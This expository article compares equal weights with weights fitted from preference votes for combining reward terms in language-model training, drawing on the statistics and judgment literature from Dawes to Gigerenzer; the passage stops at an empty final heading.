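# Equal weights or fitted weights for combining several reward terms

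## What it means to weight the terms of a reward

In language model training, a reward is a number that expresses how good a response is. Developers use rewards to rank responses and to train a model, called the policy, to write responses that receive higher rewards. Quality has several aspects, so developers often score each one separately, multiply each score by a number, and add the results. Each score is a reward term, and the number it is multiplied by is its weight.

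Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Response A explains the interaction correctly but mentions the pharmacist only in its last line. Response B is vaguer about the mechanism but opens with the warning and reads easily. A judge scores each response from 0 to 1 on each of three terms.

| Term | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 |
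| Safety | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Clarity | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, response B wins by 0.73 to 0.67. With the same scores on each term but 70% of the weight on accuracy and 15% each on safety and clarity, response A wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If safety and clarity split the remaining weight evenly, response A overtakes response B when accuracy has about 45% of the weight.

The combined reward is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K, where r_k is the score on term k, w_k is its weight and K is the number of terms. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one; there each r_k is 0 or 1 and the weights add up to one. In such a sum, a high score on one term can offset a low score on another, so dangerous advice can outscore safe advice by being clearer if the weight on safety is small enough. *Ratings and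 rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of country and university league tables, calls this property "compensatory".

Equal weights give every term the same w_k. The reward for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds a term for a correct answer and a term for the required format at the same weight. Assigned weights come from the judgment of a person or a language model, such as a designer's decision to count safety double. Fitted weights come from data, usually people's votes on which of two responses is better. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model in which a small network learns from such votes how to weight the scores on separate attributes.

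Even with equal weights, developers still have to choose the terms and decide what a high score on each one means, so that a high score on "length" indicates a suitable length rather than a long text. A developer who splits clarity into three criteria triples its weight without changing the weight assigned to any criterion. Yang and colleagues show a case in which equal weights give a higher score to a response that gets the capital of France wrong than to one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing, and the rubric has a separate criterion for each.

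### Fitting weights from preference votes

The usual method for fitting weights is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a voter prefers A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the differences.

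When the reward is a weighted sum, the difference between A's reward and B's is also a weighted sum, Σ w_k d_k, where d_k is A's score on term k minus B's. For the ibuprofen pair, the differences are 0.3 on accuracy, −0.4 on safety and −0.1 on clarity. Fitting the weights is therefore a logistic regression (a regression for yes/no outcomes) with no constant term. Each vote is a row, and the score differences are the inputs.

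Suppose the voter chose response A. Trial weights of 2, 1 and 1 make the weighted difference 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the model gives this vote a probability of 52%. Raising the accuracy weight to 4 increases the probability to 67%. Fitting to this vote alone would therefore raise the accuracy weight, but a vote in which the more accurate response lost would lower it. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting rule, picks the weights that make the whole set of observed votes most probable. A computer can find these weights in small steps. For each vote, it subtracts the loser's scores from the winner's, multiplies the differences by the probability that the model gave to the loser, and adds a fraction of the result to the weights. Votes that the model already predicts well barely change the weights. The computer stops when the changes from all the votes cancel out.

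Only the ratios of the fitted weights affect which response ranks higher. Their overall size reflects how consistently people vote. Doubling every weight keeps each ranking the same but moves every predicted probability further from 50%.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used this procedure with 14 terms in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They prompted a language model to score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, and added the response's length as the last term. They standardised the terms (rescaled each to mean zero and standard deviation one) and took the differences between the two responses in each pair. They then ran the regression with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. On a public set of human votes about chatbot replies, with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235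 for having enough detail, 0.187 for factuality and 0.184 for readability.

The fitted weights depend on the scoring model and the other terms in the regression, as well as on the voters' taste. When Go and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a smaller model, Flan-T5, as the scorer, the weight on helpfulness fell to 0.037 and the weight on readability turned negative, at −0.120, although the order of the weights stayed broadly similar apart from a few terms. With either scorer, taking account of the user's individual preferences got a slightly negative weight, even though the prompt had defined a high score on it as good. Most of the terms were positively correlated. Each weight in such a regression measures what a term adds once the others are included, so a term can get little weight if another term carries the same information.

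### Spread, correlation and influence

Equal weights do not always give terms equal influence. Suppose a judge scores accuracy from 0 to 1 and clarity from 1 to 10, and three responses receive 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for accuracy and 6, 7 and 8 for clarity. The plain sums are 6.9, 7.8 and 8.1, so the responses rank in order of clarity and the least accurate comes first. Standardising turns the accuracy scores into 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40 and the clarity scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sums become −0.38, 0.56 and −0.18, and the second response, which is good on both terms, ranks first.

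A term's influence on the ranking depends on its weight times its spread, w_k × σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of its scores over the responses being compared. A term that never varies has no influence. The NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, published the example of a school district that bases half of each teacher's rating on classroom observation and half on a test-score measure. If every teacher gets the same observation score, the test-score measure alone determines the ranking. Among yes/no criteria, one that half the responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.5 and one that 95% meet has a standard deviation of 0.22, so at equal weight the second has less than half the influence of the first.

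Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who averages publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two each have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, then publications account for 7/9, or 78%, of the variance of the index. (The paper prints 1/63 for each of the others, which must be a slip for 1/9, since the three shares have to add up to one.) Standardising the variables gives them equal influence here, but correlation can make their influence unequal again. When all three are standardised and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, even though the weights are still equal.

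The same problem arises in training. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines two rewards on different numerical scales. Adding the raw rewards and normalising only the total made one reward dominate the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. The paper instead uses the method introduced in *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward separately among the responses to one prompt and then adds them.

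*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that skewed scores, ties or an outlier can leave most of the signal on a single response even after standardising, if there are few responses per prompt. Rescaling can also magnify noise. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a judge's average scores for responses that do and do not meet each rubric criterion. They then used the true labels to make that gap the same for every criterion. On one data set, the share of response groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap enlarges the judge's errors on that criterion.

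Correlation between terms is a harder problem, because there is no agreed sense in which it distorts the weights. With standardised terms, the covariance of the total with term k is w_k plus the sum, over the other terms, of each term's weight times its correlation with term k, so positively correlated terms increase each other's influence on the total. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) estimated that this shared variation made up 49% of the variance of the sum in a tool-calling task with three rewards. Their correction transforms the rewards into uncorrelated components before weighting them. But with weights of 1.0 and 0.3, it puts a negative weight on the lighter reward once the correlation passes 0.55. In a mathematics task, the policy accordingly learned to avoid the required format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.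 Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant for the raw rewards.

### Estimation error

Choosing between equal and fitted weights means trading a fixed error against one that shrinks as votes accumulate. Equal weights ignore the votes. If people care about accuracy twice as much as clarity, equal weights are wrong by the same amount after ten votes as after ten million. Statisticians call this fixed error bias. Fitted weights can in principle match what people care about, but they change with the sample of voters, and this variability is called variance. The estimation error is the gap between the weights fitted to a finite sample and the weights that unlimited data would give.

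Suppose unlimited votes would give three standardised, uncorrelated terms weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Equal weights of one third would then have a total squared error of 0.022. In logistic regression, each vote adds at most a quarter of the squared score difference to the information about a fitted weight, and the difference between two independent standardised scores has a variance of 2. After n votes, each fitted weight therefore has a variance of at least about 2/n, and the total for three weights is at least about 6/n. This minimum is 0.06 at 100 votes, nearly three times the error of equal weights, and 0.006 at 1,000 votes, less than a third of that error. Fitted weights need at least about 280 votes to match the accuracy of equal weights.

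Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of fitted weights when the true reward is a weighted sum. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times √(d/n), apart from a small term for the confidence level, where d is the number of weights and n the number of votes. Halving this bound takes four times as many votes, and each extra reward term raises it.

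Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error in the fitted weights counts errors lightly when they affect combinations of terms on which the compared responses hardly differ. If accuracy and clarity rise and fall together in nearly every pair, the votes determine their combined weight but not how to split it between them. A correlation of 0.9 between two terms multiplies the variance of each fitted weight by about five. This hardly affects predictions for similar pairs, but a trained policy may write responses that score high on one term and low on the other. They prove that for any sample size there are cases in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward.

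Two studies give some indication of how many votes a fit needs in practice. Go and colleagues fitted their 14 weights twice, on separate sets of votes, and compared the scores that the two fits gave to the same responses. Agreement became stable above about 500 votes. This is evidence only of low variance, because two fits can agree and still share a bias. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a model with three weights fitted to 1,812 human preferences, or about 600 per weight. The model showed no overfitting when tested on held-out data.

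An error in the weights also does less harm than you would expect from its size, because many different sets of weights rank most responses in the same order. This is called the flat maximum.

### Predicting a judgment and deciding a value

Estimation error is meaningful only when there is something to estimate. If the aim is to predict how a group of people will vote, their votes can be observed, and held-out votes can test any set of weights, including equal ones. Whether to fit the weights is then a practical question about sample size, noise and correlation.

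How much safety should count relative to clarity is a separate question. The Human Development Index combines income, education and life expectancy and gives them equal importance. Paruolo and colleagues describe both choices, the three dimensions and their equal importance, as normative, meaning that they depend on a system of norms and values. Nobody has observed a country's true level of development, so there is no outcome to regress on the three terms.

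Preference votes record only what certain voters preferred, so they don't supply the missing outcome. Suppose the voters on medical answers skim, and favour a warm tone over a correct dose. A regression on their votes will put a small weight on accuracy. With unlimited votes it will estimate that weight perfectly, but a hospital would still be foolish to adopt the weights. Data can also show the hospital which terms the judge scores reliably or which responses each set of weights would select, but the hospital still has to decide whether to let these voters set the policy's priorities.

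The two aims also call for different treatment of scale. As Paruolo and colleagues explain, the ratio of two weights gives the rise in one variable that makes up for a fall of one unit in the other. If the hospital decides that losing 0.1 of accuracy is as bad as losing 0.3 of clarity, it should give accuracy three times the weight of clarity and apply the weights to the raw scores, since standardising would change that trade-off with every new batch of responses. In a regression on votes with no penalty on the size of the weights, scale doesn't matter, because dividing a term's scores by ten makes its fitted weight ten times larger and leaves every prediction the same.

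## Unit weights against regression in predicting people's outcomes

Psychologists compared equal weights with fitted ones long before developers combined reward terms. They wanted to predict an outcome (the criterion), such as a student's grades, from several scores already on file (the predictors). In a reward model, the predictors correspond to the reward terms and the criterion to the preference votes. Unit weights are +1 or −1 on standardised predictors, with each sign chosen so that the weighted predictor rises with the outcome. Once the students' grades are known, researchers can check which weights predicted them best.

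Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights optimise the prediction, as regression weights do, and "improper" if they are chosen by intuition, set at random or made equal. Paul Meehl's 1954 review had concluded that regression predicts people's outcomes better than experts do. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) then tested how much this advantage depended on the exact weights.

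One data set covers 861 psychiatric patients who took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores, and were later diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists tried to predict the diagnosis from the scores. Another data set covers 90 first-year psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois, with ten predictors that include aptitude tests, college grades and peer ratings. Eighty other Illinois students and 41 University of Oregon students predicted the first-year students' grades. Another covers 111 graduate students at Oregon. The outcome was a later faculty rating, and the three predictors were an entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The judges were the admissions committee, but only 23 of these students had committee ratings on a comparable scale. In the last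 data set, which is artificial, experimenters gave each ellipse in a series a value that depended on its size, eccentricity and greyness, and people estimated the values.

Dawes's table gives the correlation of each kind of prediction with the criterion:

| Criterion | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
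| Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipse values | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

A model of a judge is a regression of the judge's predictions on the predictors, so its weights are the ones the judge implicitly used. Dawes and Corrigan fixed the signs of the random weights in advance and drew their sizes from a normal distribution, 10,000 times for each data set. Cross-validated regression fits the weights to some of the people and tests them on the others. The last column tests the weights on the same people used to fit them, so noise inflates its values.

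Equal weights predicted better than the judges and the models of judges in every row. They also predicted better than cross-validated regression on grades and faculty ratings, but clearly worse on diagnosis. The two rows for grades use the same 90 students, so they count as one win rather than two, and a gap of 0.03 among 90 students could easily be chance. The ellipses don't test equal weights, because their value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the values on the three dimensions. This formula treats the dimensions alike, so equal weights were bound to be about the best.

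The experts' implicit weights did badly. In the four rows about people, they never beat random weights by more than 0.01, and for faculty ratings they were 0.14 behind. Apart from the signs, the experts' sense of how much each predictor mattered added almost nothing. This is a reason to be cautious about assigned weights, although Dawes inferred these weights from the experts' predictions rather than asking the experts to state them.

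Equal weights must predict better than random weights do on average. Averaging thousands of randomly weighted sums cancels out the differences between their weights and leaves an equally weighted sum, which predicts better than the individual sums typically do. If the random sums correlate at 0.30 with the outcome and at 0.78 with each other, their average correlates at 0.30/√0.78, or 0.34, with the outcome.

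### The flat maximum

The flat maximum explains how equal weights can do well without being close to the best ones. Take k standardised terms x₁ to x_k, where r_ij is the correlation between terms i and j (and r_ii is 1). Let A be their sum with weights a_i, and B their sum with weights b_i. The covariance of two sums is the total of the covariances of every pair of their parts, so

corr(A, B) = Σ a_i b_j r_ij / √(Σ a_i a_j r_ij × Σ b_i b_j r_ij),

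where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, two sums that disagree about which term matters more. If X and Y have correlation r, the formula gives (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). The two sums correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, at 0.93 when r is 0.5, and at only 0.50 when r is −0.5.

The comparison with equal weights simplifies if every pair of terms has the same correlation r. Write S for 1 + (k − 1)r, which is the covariance of each term with the plain sum. The plain sum then has a variance of kS. If the other weights have mean m, and v is their standard deviation divided by m, the weighted sum has a covariance of kmS with the plain sum and a variance of km²(S + v²(1 − r)). Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

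corr² = S / (S + v²(1 − r)).

Five terms with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a mean weight of 3 and a v² of 0.22. With r = 0.3, S is 2.2, so the squared correlation between this weighted sum and the equally weighted sum is 2.2/2.36 = 0.93, and the correlation is 0.97. Any weighted sum's correlation with the criterion equals the best sum's correlation with the criterion multiplied by the correlation between the two sums. So if these were the best weights and they reached a correlation of 0.50, equal weights would reach 0.48.

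One dominant term changes the result. The table gives the correlation between the equally weighted sum and the sum with each set of weights.

| Correlation between the terms | Weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Weights 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

More terms also help, because S grows with k while v² need not. Dawes traces the finding to Wilks (1938), who showed that differently weighted sums of many positively correlated variables are almost the same.

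The equally weighted sum was closer to the best weighted sum in some of Dawes's own datasets than in others. Dividing the equal-weights column of his table by the last column gives the correlation between the two sums. It is 0.89 for faculty ratings and 0.87 for grades but 0.74 for diagnosis, the one comparison that equal weights lost. Negative correlations between predictors are a particular danger for equal weights, and selection can produce them. For example, a department that admits students with low test scores only if their grades are high will find test scores and grades negatively correlated among the students it admits.

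### Wainer's theorem and its critics

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to limit how much predictive accuracy could be lost by using equal weights, even when the researcher knows the best weights exactly. With a single standardised predictor, the variance lost by using the wrong weight is the square of the error in the weight. If the best weight is 0.9, any weight between 0.8 and 1.0 loses at most 1% of the criterion's variance. With several uncorrelated predictors, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each predictor.

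The equal-weights theorem assumes a standardised criterion, k uncorrelated standardised predictors, and best weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to Wainer, giving every predictor a weight of 0.5 then reduces the explained share of the criterion's variance by less than k/96 on average. The figure should be k/48, because the proof integrates over that interval without dividing by its width, one half, to get the average.

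Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, credits Laughlin (1978) with correcting the theorem and adds a more damaging objection. When the predictors are uncorrelated, the variance they explain is the sum of their squared weights, which can't exceed 1. Weights that average 0.5 contribute at least 0.25 each on average, so the theorem's conditions can hold for at most three predictors. Three such predictors would explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights would lose about 6 percentage points. In Dawes's data on people, even the best weights in hindsight explain no more than 48% of the variance.

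Wainer also claims, correctly, that the result holds for any interval of the same width, but the loss can then be a large share of the variance that the best weights explain. If the best weights lie between 0 and 0.5, each predictor explains 1/12 of the variance on average, and equal weights lose 1/48, a quarter of that. Wainer would avoid part of this loss by discarding predictors with very small weights.

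Wainer argues that equal weights should compare better with regression on new people than on the people used to fit the regression, because estimation error and a few extreme cases can distort regression weights but not equal ones. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem.

Rozeboom replaces the theorem with a general formula for the correlation between equally and unequally weighted sums. It gives the same result as the formula above when all the correlations are equal, and is approximately right when they differ if r is their average. For 20 items whose v² is below 0.5, the expected squared correlation is above 0.92 if the items' average correlation is 0.2, and above 0.96 if it is 0.4.

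The approximation fails when the terms form groups and the best weights differ between those groups. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria about correctness and ten about style, and the criteria correlate at 0.5 within each group and 0.1 across groups. If the best weights are 3 for correctness and 1 for style, the formula with the average correlation predicts that equal weights will correlate at 0.99 with the best sum. The true correlation is 0.92, because responses differ a great deal in whether they are stronger on correctness or on style, and the unequal weights make the score depend on that difference. Rozeboom sees little reason in his results to prefer equal weights in practice, but he concludes that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort".

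*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026), an audit of language models, illustrates both the flat maximum and its limit. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked 37 models to answer a questionnaire as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, and compared the answers with those of 263 real employees. Their score combines five terms: the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions, the reliability of one scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance (mediation), and the differences between demographic groups. The default weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. Equal weights gave almost the same ranking of models as the default weights; the Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Putting half the weight on correlations and half on reliability reduced the rank correlation with the default order to 0.50.

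The 0.99 comes from a mild test, since the default weights were already close to equal. Their v² is 0.075, compared with 1.5 for the weights that changed the order. A term's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. The models' mediation scores run from 0 to almost 1, so mediation strongly affects the ranking at a weight of 0.20, and the third set of weights removes that influence. Reliability scores run only from 0.92 to 0.98, so reliability has little influence even with half the weight.

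Two sets of weights can produce rankings that correlate at 0.99 and still disagree about which of two close systems is better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored a statistical generator that uses no language model and was fitted to employees other than those it had to imitate. It beat the best language model by 0.824 to 0.814 with the default weights but lost by 0.773 to 0.792 with equal weights.

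### How many observations regression needs

Equal weights can lose accuracy when the true weights differ, but a regression has to estimate its weights, which introduces error. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) studied this trade-off analytically. According to Wainer's summary, they found that predictions made with unit weights often correlate better with the criterion in a new sample than those made with regression weights, and almost never do drastically worse. They no longer support unit weights when a large sample allows a researcher to reject the hypothesis that the true weights are equal. Wainer disagrees, because equal weights lose little accuracy even then. A significance test can detect differences too small to matter for prediction, but with a sample that large, estimation error is no longer a reason to avoid fitted weights.

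Dawes gives a rule of thumb, based on simulations by several researchers, that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it beats unit weights on new data. He adds that the number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors correlate.

A large-sample approximation shows how much the number can move. Let R² be the share of variance that the best weights explain, and c the correlation between the equally weighted sum and the best one. Errors in the fitted weights add noise with a variance of about (k − 1)(1 − R²)/n to the regression's predictions, where n is the sample size. The squared correlation of those predictions with the best sum is therefore about R² divided by R² plus this noise. Setting it equal to c² gives the sample at which regression catches up:

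n ≈ (k − 1) × (1 − R²)/R² × c²/(1 − c²).

For the five terms with weights of 5 to 1 and correlations of 0.3, regression needs about 170 observations, or 34 per predictor, to match unit weights if the best weights explain a quarter of the variance. If they explain half, it needs about 57, or 11 per predictor. With weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a quarter of the variance explained, it needs about 23, fewer than five per predictor. The rule of thumb therefore suits a moderately predictable outcome and moderately unequal weights, and can be badly wrong in other cases.

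The approximation also helps explain Dawes's results. After the usual downward adjustment of R² for overfitting, regression should need about 55 patients to match equal weights on diagnosis, and the sample had 861. For grades it should need about 95 students, and the sample had 90, which fits the near tie. For faculty ratings it should need only about 30. Dawes fitted the weights on half the sample, or about 55 students, so regression should have reached a correlation of about 0.50, but it reached 0.38. With so few students in the test half, this correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. Much of the largest advantage of equal weights over regression may therefore be due to how the sample happened to be split.

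Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They drew small samples from large sets of real and synthetic data, derived several kinds of weights from each sample, and measured how well each kind predicted the criterion in the full set. One alternative to regression was correlation weights, which weight each predictor by its correlation with the criterion and ignore its overlap with the other predictors.

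Correlation weights are fitted to data, but they are much steadier than regression weights when predictors overlap. Suppose two predictors correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.50 and 0.45 with the criterion. The regression weights are 0.50 and 0. If the second predictor's correlation with the criterion were 0.50 instead, both regression weights would be 0.26. That difference of 0.05 is well within sampling error for 100 people, yet it determines whether the second predictor gets any weight in the regression. The correlation weights would only change from 0.50 and 0.45 to 0.50 and 0.50.

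According to Nelson's *Simpler Isn't Better* (2018), Dana and Dawes concluded that social scientists should weight predictors equally or by their correlations in almost every situation they are likely to meet. Nelson instead reports that ordinary regression weights predict better than these simple alternatives in realistic simulations. The approximation suggests that the better method depends on how unequal the true weights are and how strongly the predictors overlap, so the choice of simulated data can determine the result.

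All of these comparisons also draw the test cases and the fitting cases from the same population. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) accept that equal weights can predict better than fitted ones when estimation error exceeds the true differences in importance, but they caution that this literature doesn't establish that linear models generally predict better in unseen environments.

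### Known signs and chosen predictors

Unit weights use no data on the outcome, but they depend on people to choose the predictors and their signs. According to Dawes, people are good at this but bad at combining the predictors. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict it.

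The random weights in Dawes's table show how much the signs contribute, since these weights contain no other information about importance. Dawes reviewed a variety of situations in which such weights did better than human judges in an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. The signs of the random weights came from prior knowledge, while regression had to learn its signs from the sample. The table has no column for a regression prevented from choosing the wrong sign, which would have used both prior knowledge and data.

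With equal weights, giving a predictor the wrong sign is worse than leaving it out. If five predictors each correlate at 0.3 with the criterion and with each other, their sum correlates at 0.45 with the criterion. Dropping one lowers this to 0.44, while including it with the wrong sign lowers it to 0.36. Wainer therefore tells researchers to discard any predictor whose direction they don't know. He also suggests running a regression as a check. If a predictor still gets a large negative weight after being reversed to point in the expected direction, it may be correcting for another predictor, an effect that equal weights would miss. The same question arises over the negative weight that Go and colleagues found for readability with their smaller scoring model. A designer using equal weights would have given readability a positive weight.

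The predictors must also have what Dawes calls "conditionally monotone" relationships with the criterion, meaning that a higher value on a predictor always points to a higher criterion, whatever the other predictors' values. These relationships needn't be linear. For example, the ellipse formula, which consists entirely of products, correlated at 0.97 with a plain sum. But raw response length doesn't qualify, because a response can be too short or too long.

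Unit weights can predict outcomes well when the predictors are well chosen. Dawes predicted how happy couples were by subtracting their rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. Among 27 people at Oregon who recorded both rates, the difference correlated at 0.40 with their self-rated happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor alone. In a replication with 28 couples in Texas, the correlation was 0.81. These samples are tiny, but overfitting cannot explain the correlations because the weights were fixed before anyone saw the data.

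Dawes also recommends equal weights when there is no criterion to fit the weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition, but opponents said the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman (1976) asked the policymakers what mattered and arrived at three dimensions: stopping a person from firing back, serious injury, and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

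Choosing a bullet was a decision about values, and equal weights did not make it neutral. Only eight of the bullets were worth considering, because for each of the others, some rival was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on at least one. Any sensible weights would have led to one of the eight, but which one depended on the weights. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving equal weights to these two dimensions and stopping power counted harm about twice as heavily as stopping power.

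## Counting cues against regression on twenty data sets

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, point out that Dawes cross-validated the regression weights but not the equal weights. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, corrected this by having every method learn from one half of the data and predict the other half. They used 20 data sets, 10 of them from a textbook on applied regression.

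The data sets contain between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 predictors ("cues" in this literature). The outcomes include house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and homelessness in American cities. The task is always to predict which of two objects has the higher outcome. Predicting a preference vote has the same form, with responses as the objects and reward terms as the cues. Czerlinski and colleagues used a random half of the objects for fitting and tested each method on pairs from the other half. They turned numerical cues into yes/no cues by splitting them at the median.

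Tallying learns only the direction of each cue. It then counts the cues that favour each object, picks the object with more, and guesses if they tie. This is unit weighting with signs learned from data. Take-the-best also ranks the cues by validity, which is R/(R + W), where R is the number of pairs the cue gets right on its own and W the number it gets wrong. It goes down the list until a cue favours one of the objects, picks that object and ignores the remaining cues. Multiple regression estimates a weight for every cue, predicts each object's outcome and picks the object with the higher prediction.

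### One comparison by hand

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) print part of the homelessness data, which cover 50 cities, in *One-Reason Decision Making*. The cues are in order of validity, and a 1 means that the cue points to more homelessness.

| Cue | Chicago | New Orleans | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High temperature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
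| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 6,618 | 2,671 | 5,024 |

Between Chicago and New Orleans, the vacancy rate and public housing favour Chicago, temperature favours New Orleans, and the other three cues are tied. Tallying therefore picks Chicago by two cues to one. Take-the-best finds a tie on rent control, so it moves to the vacancy rate and picks Chicago too. Both methods are correct. If Chicago had plenty of public housing, each city would have one cue in its favour and tallying would have to guess, but take-the-best would still pick Chicago.

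Both methods wrongly pick New York over Chicago. Tallying picks New York because it has two cues in its favour and Chicago has one. Take-the-best picks New York on rent control alone. That cue has a validity of 0.90, meaning it is right in 90% of the pairs in which only one city has rent control.

### Accuracy in fitting and in prediction

The table gives the average results over the 20 data sets. Minimalist is a version of take-the-best that goes through the cues in random order.

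| Method | Cues looked up | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fits the known data best, but its accuracy drops nine percentage points on new data, while tallying and take-the-best drop four each. Tallying predicts new data only one point better than regression. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, the 95% confidence intervals for each data set are no wider than 0.4 points. These narrow intervals reflect repeated random splits of the same data, so they don't show whether tallying's lead would hold in another 20 data sets.

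Minimalist uses the direction of each cue but no information about its importance, and it still scores 15 points above guessing. Ranking the cues adds another six points. As in Dawes's data, much of the predictive accuracy comes from the cues' directions.

The winner, take-the-best, makes the same choices as a weighted sum whose weights fall steeply, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because the lower cues together can never outweigh a higher one. Gigerenzer and colleagues found weights that fell this steeply in four of the 20 data sets. If the best weights have this pattern and take-the-best ranks the cues in the same order, no weighted sum can predict better. The results therefore support restricting the weights, but they don't show that equal weights are the best restriction.

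### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting prediction error into squared bias, variance and noise. They illustrate the split with an invented town whose daily temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They drew samples of 30 noisy observations and fitted curves of different degrees to each sample. A quadratic curve predicted better than a curve of degree 10 because the degree-10 curve changed so much from sample to sample. This happened even though a degree-10 curve can match the true pattern exactly and a quadratic cannot. Equal weights correspond to the quadratic in this example, and regression weights to the degree-10 curve.

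They then compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that re-ranks the remaining cues at each step, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. The greedy version accounts for overlap between cues, which take-the-best ignores. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues of steeply falling importance, the greedy version predicted better, even though take-the-best had no bias there. In another, where every cue was as strongly correlated with the outcome as possible, take-the-best predicted better. Almost all of the difference in both cases was due to variance. Whether ignoring information improves prediction therefore depends on the environment.

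Gigerenzer and Brighton cite Einhorn and Hogarth's 1975 analysis, in which tallying did well when a weighted sum could explain at most half of the outcome's variance, there were no more than ten objects per cue, and the cues were correlated. For the 14 reward terms of Go and colleagues, the limit would be 140 comparisons. However, a vote carries less information than a measured outcome such as a price, so the limit for votes is probably higher.

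### Where regression catches up

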